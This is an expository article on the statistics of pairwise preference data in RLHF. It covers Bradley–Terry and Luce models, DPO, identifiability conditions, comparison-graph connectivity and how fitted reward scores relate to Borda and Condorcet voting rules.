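# Identifying preference models richer than a single score from pairwise comparisons of AI responses

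## What does a pairwise comparison record, and what is it used to infer?

Pairwise comparison is a common way to collect judgements about the output of AI language models. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gather many such choices and train a language model to produce the kind of response people pick. To do this, they need a statistical model of how annotators choose, and the usual one gives each response a single score. Human preferences may well have more structure than that, since people disagree with one another, and one person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whether comparisons contain enough information to recover such structure is a question of identifiability, which statisticians and economists studied long before people compared AI responses.

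### The comparison record

A pairwise comparison records the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The annotator is usually a person, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also lists AI feedback and automatic verifiers as sources of labels.

A pairwise comparison records less information than the judgement behind it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes early work in which Anthropic's annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but the reward model received only a binary signal. He also points out that the chosen response need not be good, since it was only preferred to the alternative shown and both may be wrong.

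OpenAI did something similar with the rankings used to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split every ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The training loss added a separate term for each pair and did not use the fact that the same person had produced them all.

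InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Because annotators disagree, a model of their comparisons has to predict a probability. The *pair probability* $p(a \succ b)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ for a given prompt. The formulas below omit the prompt where it does not matter. The randomness can come from differences between annotators, from one annotator's inconsistency, or from both, and a single record does not distinguish these.

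### One score per response

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a *score* $s$, also called its utility or reward, and sets

$$p(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} = \sigma(s_a - s_b), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ equal the difference of their scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

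If responses A, B and C have scores 1, 0 and 0, annotators prefer A to B with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$, and A to C with the same probability. They split evenly between B and C.

A reward model is a neural network $r(x,y)$ that computes such a score from the text of the prompt and the response. Because all responses share one network, it can also score responses that no annotator ever saw. For each record, training lowers the loss

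$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose annotators choose A over B with true probability $p$, and the model's score difference is $d$. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = p$. With unlimited records of this one pair, and nothing else affecting the scores, training moves the score difference to the log-odds of $p$. In the example, that is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$.

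The Luce model extends the formula to any set $S$ of options. A chooser picks $a$ from $S$ with probability

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{s_b}}.$$

When an annotator picks one favourite from A, B and C, the probability of choosing A is $e/(e+2) \approx 0.576$, and B and C each have probability 0.212. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the model in 1959 from the axiom that the choice probabilities for a smaller set are the same options' probabilities in the full set, rescaled to add up to one. Dropping C from the example gives $0.576/(0.576+0.212) \approx 0.731$, the pair probability from before. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom and the formula are equivalent when the axiom holds for every subset. The scores can be recovered by taking the logarithm of each option's probability in the full set.

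### Where the randomness might come from

A *random utility model* proposes how the choices described by the formulas so far arise. Each chooser draws a utility for every option and takes the option with the highest. The utility of option $a$ is $U_a = s_a + \varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is noise. If the noise terms are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$, the Luce formula follows exactly.

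The proof takes a few lines. Option $a$ wins with utility $t$ if $U_a$ equals $t$ and every other utility lies below $t$. The density of $U_a$ at $t$ is $e^{s_a - t}\exp(-e^{s_a-t})$, and each rival $b$ stays below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{s_b - t})$. Independence allows multiplication. With $W = \sum_{b\in S} e^{s_b}$, integrating over $t$ gives

$$P(a \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_a} e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-W e^{-t}\big)\,dt.$$

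Now substitute $v = e^{-t}$. The integral becomes $e^{s_a}\int_0^\infty e^{-Wv}\,dv = e^{s_a}/W$, which is the Luce formula.

One motivation for Gumbel noise in the statistical literature is that, for many kinds of stimuli, the largest of a great number of them has a distribution that approaches a Gumbel. Averaging the stimuli instead gives a normal distribution, which leads to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model. The two models usually fit pairwise data almost equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues note, so the shape of the noise is hard to justify from the data. It is a stronger assumption that the noise is independent across responses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, interpret the noise as the personal taste of a randomly drawn individual. Independence then means that an individual's unusual liking for one response carries no information about their liking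 for any other, however similar the two texts are.

### Scores as energies

Physics and machine learning have another language for the same exponentials. An *energy* is a number attached to an outcome so that lower energy means higher probability, and an *energy-based model* turns energies into probabilities by

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} e^{-E(y')}.$$

The sum $Z$, called the *normaliser* or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that only relative energies matter as a result. For example, adding 5 to every energy multiplies both the numerator and the normaliser by $e^{-5}$, which cancels.

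If $E(a) = -s_a$ and the sum runs over the options in $S$, the result is the Luce formula, so the Luce model is an energy-based model whose energy is minus the score. In the example, the normaliser is $e + 1 \approx 3.72$ for the pair A and B, and $e + 2 \approx 4.72$ for all three responses. The normaliser changes with the set, but the energies do not. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as a key property of energy-based models in general that one energy function with different normalisers yields different conditional or joint distributions.

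The normaliser has two terms when comparing a pair of responses, but choosing the best of all possible responses requires a term for every text the model could write. There are too many of these to sum directly, so energy-based models need their own training methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round the large sum by cancelling it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of RLHF: find a language model $\pi$ that earns high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimum has the form

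$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is again an energy-based model, with the normaliser $Z(x)$ running over all responses. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ disappears. What remains can serve as a score. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the language model in training and set

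$$h_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss for one record is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss with $h_\theta$ in place of $r$, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the reference model produces each a third of the time, and $\beta = 1$. If their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the optimal model produces A with probability 0.576 and B and C with probability 0.212 each. The log-ratios to the reference are 0.547 for A and −0.453 for B, and they differ by 1, as do the rewards. DPO is the Bradley–Terry model under a change of variables, so it relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

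### What it means to identify a model

The Luce model obeys a rule with the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). For any two options $a$ and $b$, and any sets $S$ and $T$ that contain both,

$$\frac{P(a\mid S)}{P(b\mid S)} = \frac{P(a\mid T)}{P(b\mid T)}.$$

Whether annotators obey it too is an empirical matter, and testing it raises the question of which data could reveal a violation.

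A model's parameters are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine them uniquely, apart from changes that alter no prediction. Adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt is harmless because it leaves every choice probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and InstructGPT's developers shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A more serious problem arises when two settings of a model give the same predictions for the kind of data collected but different predictions about something else. A parameter is *partially identified* when the data narrow it to a range but don't determine its value.

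A model that gives each response a single score cannot fit every set of pairwise preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. To fit these preferences, A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible.

Different parameters can produce the same pair probability. If half the annotators have scores of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other half have the reverse, the probability that A is preferred is $\tfrac12(0.731) + \tfrac12(0.269) = 0.5$. The probability is also 0.5 if every annotator has equal scores for A and B. No number of further comparisons between A and B by unlabelled annotators can distinguish these two populations.

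The third problem is that a finite sample may estimate the parameters poorly. It is the only one of these problems that goes away with more data of the same kind. In the original example, the estimated score difference of 1 between A and B has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000. In a small sample, A may win every comparison, in which case the best-fitting difference is infinite.

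A preference model's scores can be unique and precisely estimated but still predict the wrong probabilities. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and each pair is compared equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are unique up to a constant, and a large sample estimates them precisely. But all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 0.5 for every pair instead of 0.7.

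### Four ways to be richer than one score

A *richer model* is any preference model that is more than one score per response passed through a fixed curve such as $\sigma$. One way to build it is to give an energy to each pair. A network reads both responses together and outputs a pair probability, as in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), where the loss is smallest at the true pair probability, whatever that may be. In energy terms, the outcome "$a$ beats $b$" has an energy $E(a,b)$, and

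$$p(a\succ b) = \frac{e^{-E(a,b)}}{e^{-E(a,b)}+e^{-E(b,a)}}.$$

These energies don't have to come from separate scores, so preferences can be circular, but the model has more parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) count $n(n-1)/2$ free pair probabilities among $n$ responses, compared with $n-1$ free scores, in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities compared with 9 scores.

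Another approach gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. Thurstone's model, in its general form, uses a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each response. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) does not assume a normal distribution and uses a neural network to assign an energy to every possible reward value of a response. The rewards of different responses may also be correlated, for example when a reader who likes one terse answer tends to like the next.

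If people fall into groups with different tastes, a *mixture* describes them. Group $h$ makes up a share $\omega_h$ of the population and has its own scores $s^{(h)}$, so that

$$p(a\succ b) = \sum_h \omega_h\,\sigma\big(s^{(h)}_a - s^{(h)}_b\big).$$

The records carry no group labels, and both the shares and the scores have to come out of the pooled choices.

Finally, the score of a response may depend on the set $S$ of responses on offer. This score, $s_a(S)$, replaces $s_a$ in the Luce formula. Fang and colleagues describe a restricted version for pairs, in which features of the particular comparison shift the scores, much as playing at home shifts a football team's chances. Without some restriction of this kind, $s_a(S)$ can reproduce any positive choice probabilities, so choices from one set provide no information about choices from another.

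## When does one score per response fit the comparisons, and is that score unique?

### A test on three responses

The Bradley–Terry model restricts the pair probabilities themselves, so anyone who knows those probabilities can test the model without estimating a single score. Let $O(a,b) = p(a \succ b)/p(b \succ a)$ be the odds that annotators prefer $a$ to $b$. Under the model these odds equal $e^{s_a - s_b}$, so for any three responses

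$$O(A,B)\,O(B,C)\,O(C,A) = e^{(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A)} = 1.$$

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel, and any two of the pair probabilities determine the third. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. The odds are 7/3 in both cases, so the model fits only if the odds of A over C are (7/3)² = 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

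Conversely, if the product of the odds is 1 for every triple, then one score per response fits the comparisons, provided that annotators compare every pair and no pair probability is 0 or 1. Any response $R$ can serve as a reference, with scores defined by $s_a = \log O(a,R)$. The condition on $a$, $b$ and $R$ is $O(a,b)\,O(b,R)\,O(R,a) = 1$. Because $O(R,a) = 1/O(a,R)$, this rearranges to $\log O(a,b) = s_a - s_b$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the *comparison graph*, each point is a response and each link joins a pair that annotators compared. If some pairs are missing, the product of the odds has to equal 1 around every closed loop in this graph, not only around triples.

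The test is more demanding when the graph has more loops. A connected graph with $n$ responses and $m$ links has $m - n + 1$ independent conditions, so ten responses give 36 if annotators compare every pair. Two responses with one link give none, and a pair of scores can reproduce any pair probability strictly between 0 and 1. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that some public datasets contain only two responses per prompt. A good fit to such data is no evidence that the Bradley–Terry model holds within a prompt. The data can test the model only through the constraints that the reward network imposes across prompts, which tests the network and the choice model jointly.

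Preferences can fail the test without forming a cycle. If annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.75 in the example above, the preferences still rank the responses A, B, C, but the test requires 0.845. These preferences even satisfy a stricter rule that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity: if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each with probability at least one half, then $a$ beats $c$ with probability at least the larger of the two. Every model that passes score differences through a fixed increasing curve satisfies this rule, so checking it cannot distinguish one curve from another. The odds test is specific to the logistic curve, but other curves can come close to passing. Thurstone's normal curve would require 0.853 for the third pair where Bradley–Terry requires 0.845, and it would take roughly 18,000 comparisons of each pair before that gap reached two standard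 errors. Larger failures are easier to detect. If all three probabilities are 0.7, the log-odds miss their required sum by 0.85, which is more than twice the standard error of 0.38 given by 100 comparisons of each pair.

### Which scores the comparisons fix

If the pair probabilities pass the test, the log-odds of each compared pair equal the difference between its two scores. These differences add up along a path in the comparison graph, so if A is linked to D through B and C, $s_A - s_D$ is the sum of three known log-odds. The scores in a connected part of the graph are therefore unique up to a constant added to all of them. Statisticians usually fix this constant by making the scores in that part sum to zero.

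If no comparisons connect two groups of responses, the data can't determine the difference between the groups' scores. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. The data may fix $s_A - s_B = 1$ and $s_C - s_D = 1$. Adding 10 to the scores of A and B doesn't change the predictions for the compared pairs, but it moves the predicted probability that A beats C almost to 1. Subtracting 10 moves it almost to 0. Comparing a response from one pair with a response from the other, such as B with C, would fix the difference.

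In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so every prompt forms at least one separate part of the comparison graph, and the scores have one free constant per prompt. This constant does not affect choices between responses to one prompt, but it means that a reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe does not show that the poem is better of its kind. DPO fixes the constant because its language model's probabilities must add up to one, though it is disputed whether other non-uniqueness undermines DPO. A language model can also write far more responses than annotators see, and each unseen response is an isolated point in the graph. If each response's score could be set independently, the comparisons would not constrain the score of an unseen response. The score that a reward network gives it comes from how the network generalises.

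### When the best fit is infinite

A connected graph makes the scores unique when the pair probabilities are known. With a finite set of records, the best-fitting scores may be infinite even if the graph is connected. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that a finite and unique best fit exists if and only if, however the responses are split into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other.

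To see why, suppose that annotators compared responses across the two groups and no response in the second group ever beat one in the first. Raising every score in the first group by the same amount leaves score differences within each group unchanged but makes every recorded win across the groups more probable, so the fit keeps improving however far the scores rise. A single response that wins all its comparisons is enough to cause this, and so is a group that wins all its comparisons with the other responses. For example, suppose A and B each sometimes beat the other, as do C and D, but A and B win every comparison against C and D. The best-fitting gap between the two pairs is then infinite.

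The condition matters a great deal when each pair has only one label. With three responses, the scores have a finite best fit only if the three labels contradict each other by forming a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each response then has one win and one loss, and the three scores are equal. Otherwise the labels agree with a ranking, and the top response's score diverges because it won both its comparisons. The same problem arises when a ranking is split into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. Free scores fitted to one ranking never have a finite best fit, because the top response beats all the others.

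Reward models produce finite scores in practice because networks have limited flexibility, training stops after some time, and developers may add a penalty on large scores. The size of a score gap therefore partly reflects those choices. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B, and training adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(s_A^2 + s_B^2)$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fitted gap is 2.13 and the model predicts that A wins 89% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the same data, the gap is 3.91 and the prediction is 98%.

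Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice in human feedback shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Repeated comparisons of the same pair would reveal the strength through the share of wins, at least under the Bradley–Terry model. When each pair is labelled only once, the score gaps depend entirely on how the fitted model generalises between comparisons. These gaps matter for some decisions. For example, a ranking of the three outcomes is not enough to choose between a mediocre answer and one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous.

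### Winners and losers drawn separately

So far the pair probabilities have come from annotators who look at two responses and choose. Developers also construct comparisons, for example by taking the winners from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, therefore start from the records and make no assumption about how they arose. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a record contains $a$ as the winner and $b$ as the loser. Their *conditional preference distribution* is the probability that $a$ is the winner, given that the record contains $a$ and $b$:

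$$\omega(a \succ b) = \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a,b) + P(b,a)}.$$

This is the pair probability, defined for any source of records. The Bradley–Terry model can represent it if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies $P(a,b)/P(b,a) = h(a)/h(b)$ for every pair that occurs. The left side is the odds and $\log h$ is the score, so the condition agrees with the loop test.

Now suppose the data source draws the winner from a distribution $p_+$ and, independently, the loser from a distribution $p_-$. Then $P(a,b) = p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and

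$$\frac{P(a,b)}{P(b,a)} = \frac{p_+(a)/p_-(a)}{p_+(b)/p_-(b)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly, with score $s_a = \log\big(p_+(a)/p_-(a)\big)$. For example, suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak one writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. A beats B with probability $2.5/3.5 \approx 0.714$, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability $2.5/2.9 \approx 0.862$. The corresponding odds are 2.5, 2.5 and $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$, as the test requires. Nobody expressed a preference in these data, so despite the exact fit, the score measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one does, not how good the response is.

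Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the pair probabilities, then drawing winners and losers independently from some pair of distributions produces the same probabilities. For example, losers can be drawn from any distribution $\mu$ that gives every response positive probability, and winners with probability proportional to $\mu(a)e^{s_a}$. The ratio of a response's winner probability to its loser probability is then $e^{s_a}$ up to a constant, which gives the original pair probabilities.

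Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, winners and losers in ordinary annotation records are generally dependent, and the converse does not rule this out. For example, if an annotator chooses between two responses from a language model and the winner is poor, the loser was probably worse still. This weakens a diagnostic that Pukdee and colleagues suggest, which treats strong dependence between winner and loser as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong. Their example is a dataset where someone produces each winner by editing the loser. If each edited text is compared only with its original, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs and has no loops, so the odds test cannot be applied. The problems are instead that the edit always wins, so no finite score gap fits best, and that no comparison links one pair to another.

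### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

When the pair probabilities fail the odds test, training still returns scores. To find out what they are, group the records by pair. Let $w_{ab}$ be the share of records that compare $a$ with $b$, $p_{ab}$ the true pair probability and $q_{ab} = \sigma(s_a - s_b)$ the model's prediction. The average loss is

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} w_{ab}\Big[-p_{ab}\log q_{ab} - (1-p_{ab})\log(1-q_{ab})\Big] = \sum_{\{a,b\}} w_{ab}\Big[H(p_{ab}) + D(p_{ab}\,\|\,q_{ab})\Big].$$

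Here $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of the annotators' choice, and

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Adding the two terms cancels $p\log p$ and $(1-p)\log(1-p)$ and gives back the left side. The entropy does not depend on the scores. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the average divergence between the true pair probabilities and the model's. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the minimum is zero and the fit recovers every pair probability that the data cover. If it is wrong, the fit is the nearest Bradley–Terry model, where "nearest" means the smallest average divergence.

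Because of the weights $w_{ab}$, this nearest model depends on how often annotators compare each pair. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7. These probabilities fail the odds test, which would require 0.845 for A over C given the other two. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores of A, B and C are 0.58, 0 and −0.58, and the predicted probabilities are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76. If their preferences stay the same but they compare A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores shrink to 0.45, 0 and −0.45 and the predictions become 0.61, 0.61 and 0.71.

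Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They generated pair probabilities from known scores, then altered them so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit exactly but the nearest one kept the original scores. They trained models on samples from both versions and measured how far the learned scores and predicted pair probabilities were from the true values.

As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on data that fit the model and from 0.25 to 0.07 on data that violate it. The learned scores approach the same target in both cases, as the theorem predicts. The average error in the pair probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 on the data that fit the model, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the data that violate it. Some of that 0.066 is ordinary estimation error, because even the correct model was still off by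 0.028, but the rest will remain however many comparisons are added.

### How well-connected the comparisons are

The graph conditions so far have been all-or-nothing: two responses are connected or they are not. With a real dataset the connection can be present but so weak that the score difference is hard to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a *connectivity degree*. Take two candidate score functions $f$ and $g$ and compare how much they differ on the pairs in the data with how much they differ on the responses where the model will be tested. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio:

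$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((f(a)-f(b)) - (g(a)-g(b))\big)^2\Big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f-g)}.$$

The expectation is over the compared pairs, and the variance is over test responses to the same prompt. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two score functions can be almost the same on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere.

For three responses with free scores and equal weight in the test, $\lambda$ is 3 when annotators compare all three pairs equally often. It is 1.5 when half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C. If 99% are between A and B and only 1% between B and C, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.045, and it is zero if B and C are never compared either. For free scores in general, $\lambda$ is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison network's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard a network is to cut in two.

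Pukdee and colleagues prove that the squared error in the score gaps is at most proportional to $1/\lambda$. Whether an error reverses the order of two responses depends on the *margin*, the true gap between their scores, so accuracy depends on both $\lambda$ and the margin. In their synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Drawing the losers almost entirely from the best or the worst responses lowered it. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only if the margins were already large.

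They then computed both quantities for four preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons by fitting a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons, after relabeling the pairs with a stronger reward model.

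| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP has the smallest margin but outperforms both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many safety-related comparisons and connect poorly to a general test set. UltraFeedback does best, with a larger margin than SHP but lower connectivity. These results agree with the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence for two explanatory variables, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test distribution. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but still scores slightly higher, although the difference is close to the noise between training runs. The test labels also come from a model that gives each response one score, so the experiment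 doesn't test whether one score is enough to describe people's preferences.

### What the score means when people differ

Pooled comparisons can fail the odds test even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent between all three. In the pooled data, A beats B with probability 0.69, and B beats C with the same probability. To pass the test, A would have to beat C with probability 0.83, but the actual probability is 0.74. The fitted model is only the closest single-score approximation to the pooled data, which raises the question of whose preferences that score describes.

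In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their *Borda counts*, which come from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any response. It also assumes a small penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a s_a^2$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength, since without one there may be no finite best fit.

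The proof is short. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For some positive constant $c$ that is the same for every response, this gives

$$\sum_b p(a \succ b) = \sum_b \sigma(s_a - s_b) + c\,\lambda\, s_a,$$

where both sums may include $b = a$, which adds one half to each side. The left side is the Borda count up to scaling. The right side is an increasing function of $s_a$, and it is the same function for every response. So the response with the higher Borda count has the higher score.

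*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point for each colour ranked below it on each ballot, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their pairwise choices gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0, so it predicts that red beats blue with probability 0.58, although three of the five voters prefer blue to red.

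Borda counts have other well-known weaknesses, and a fitted reward model inherits them. Voters can gain by lying. If the three blue supporters pretend to like green better than red, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5 and blue wins with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists clone effects, in which adding a similar option changes the winner. If someone adds a slightly worse copy of blue, which every voter ranks just below the original, blue gets 11 points and red 9, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models often write near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen with real responses. The survey also argues that Borda-like averaging favours responses that few people dislike, which may be one reason chatbots so often give a safe, average answer.

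The order can also change with how the pairs are sampled. If a language model generates both responses in each pair independently, the same proof applies with each rival weighted by how often the model writes it, so the score ranks responses by their win rate against the model's typical output. If the number of comparisons varies between pairs in some other way, the Borda result can fail. In the five-voter example, comparing red with blue ten times as often as the other pairs puts blue first, with a fitted probability of 0.58 of beating red.

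The theorem also depends on how flexible the reward model is. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), no rule that restricts rewards to a linear function of fixed features can reproduce the Borda count in general. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the linear reward models in the four-dataset experiment above, and it applies to large neural networks only to the extent that they can fit the pair probabilities freely.

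The fitted score also doesn't measure average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score, even though it would help the minority a great deal. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when they read about the grant, and the other 20% gain either 1 unit or 10. On average, users lose 0.6 units in the first case and gain 1.2 in the second. If each user simply picks the response they prefer, the comparisons split 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind. The fitted scores do give the right order if individual deviations from the average are independent across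 responses and have the same distribution for each, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape.

This kind of averaging can also occur when annotators have the same tastes but different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When the data are combined, the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the annotator was given. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs that contained one safe response and one response to a successful jailbreak, a prompt designed to extract harmful output. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the jailbroken response in 52.4% of the pairs, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. We would expect an intermediate rate like this from averaging over the two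 instructions, but it doesn't distinguish the Borda count from other kinds of average.

### Does the most popular response come first?

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Blue is the Condorcet winner among the five voters, but it comes second under the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues, however, prove that reward modelling ranks a Condorcet winner first if exactly one annotator labels each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites this theorem and the Borda theorem in consecutive sentences, and the two theorems look hard to reconcile.

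The difference lies in what the two theorems count as the pair probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the probability in the whole population, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Xiao and colleagues use the share of wins in the records. With one label per pair, that share is always 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is just its number of wins divided by a constant. A response that beats all $n-1$ others has the most wins and comes first. The Borda result holds in both settings, and with single labels it happens to agree with majority rule. (A response that wins every comparison also violates Ford's condition, so "first" here means first under a penalty, or in the limit as its score grows.)

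But the winner in the records may not be the winner in the population. Suppose that, for each pair, one of the five voters is picked at random to label it. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time. Red beats blue with probability 0.4 and always beats green, so it wins both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the three labels form a circle. Red is therefore more likely than blue to be the recorded winner, even though a majority prefers blue to red. Averaged over many such draws, red has 1.4 wins, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which are the Borda points divided by five. A reward network that learns from many similar prompts in effect averages over draws like these, and to that extent it recovers the population's Borda order.

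Xiao and colleagues propose that their theorem explains why RLHF works well in practice despite the Borda result. They argue that developers usually pay for only one annotator per comparison because a second would double the cost. This assumption is plausible for many datasets, but the theorem only guarantees agreement with the labels developers happened to collect.

For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with a single majority verdict before training. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by the number of rivals it beats by majority. Blue beats two, red one and green none, so blue correctly comes first. But this method records a 51% majority and a 99% majority identically, so before training begins it discards the pair probabilities that the odds test needs and that a richer model would have to explain.

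## Can pairwise comparisons identify preferences that run in a circle?

### One number for each pair

The most general model of pairwise preference has no scores. It gives each pair of responses one number, the log-odds

$$\ell_{ab} = \log\frac{p(a\succ b)}{p(b\succ a)},$$

with opposite signs in the two directions, so that $\ell_{ba} = -\ell_{ab}$. There is no other restriction. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case $\ell_{ab} = s_a - s_b$.

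Comparisons identify this model one pair at a time. As the number of comparisons of a pair grows without limit, the share won by one response converges to its probability of winning, and each probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one log-odds value. This holds even if the comparison graph is disconnected or the odds fail the three-response test.

The same model written with pair energies has one redundant number per pair. The pair probability is $\sigma(E(b,a) - E(a,b))$, so adding the same amount to both energies of a pair doesn't change the probability. Setting $E(a,b) = -\ell_{ab}/2$ removes the redundancy.

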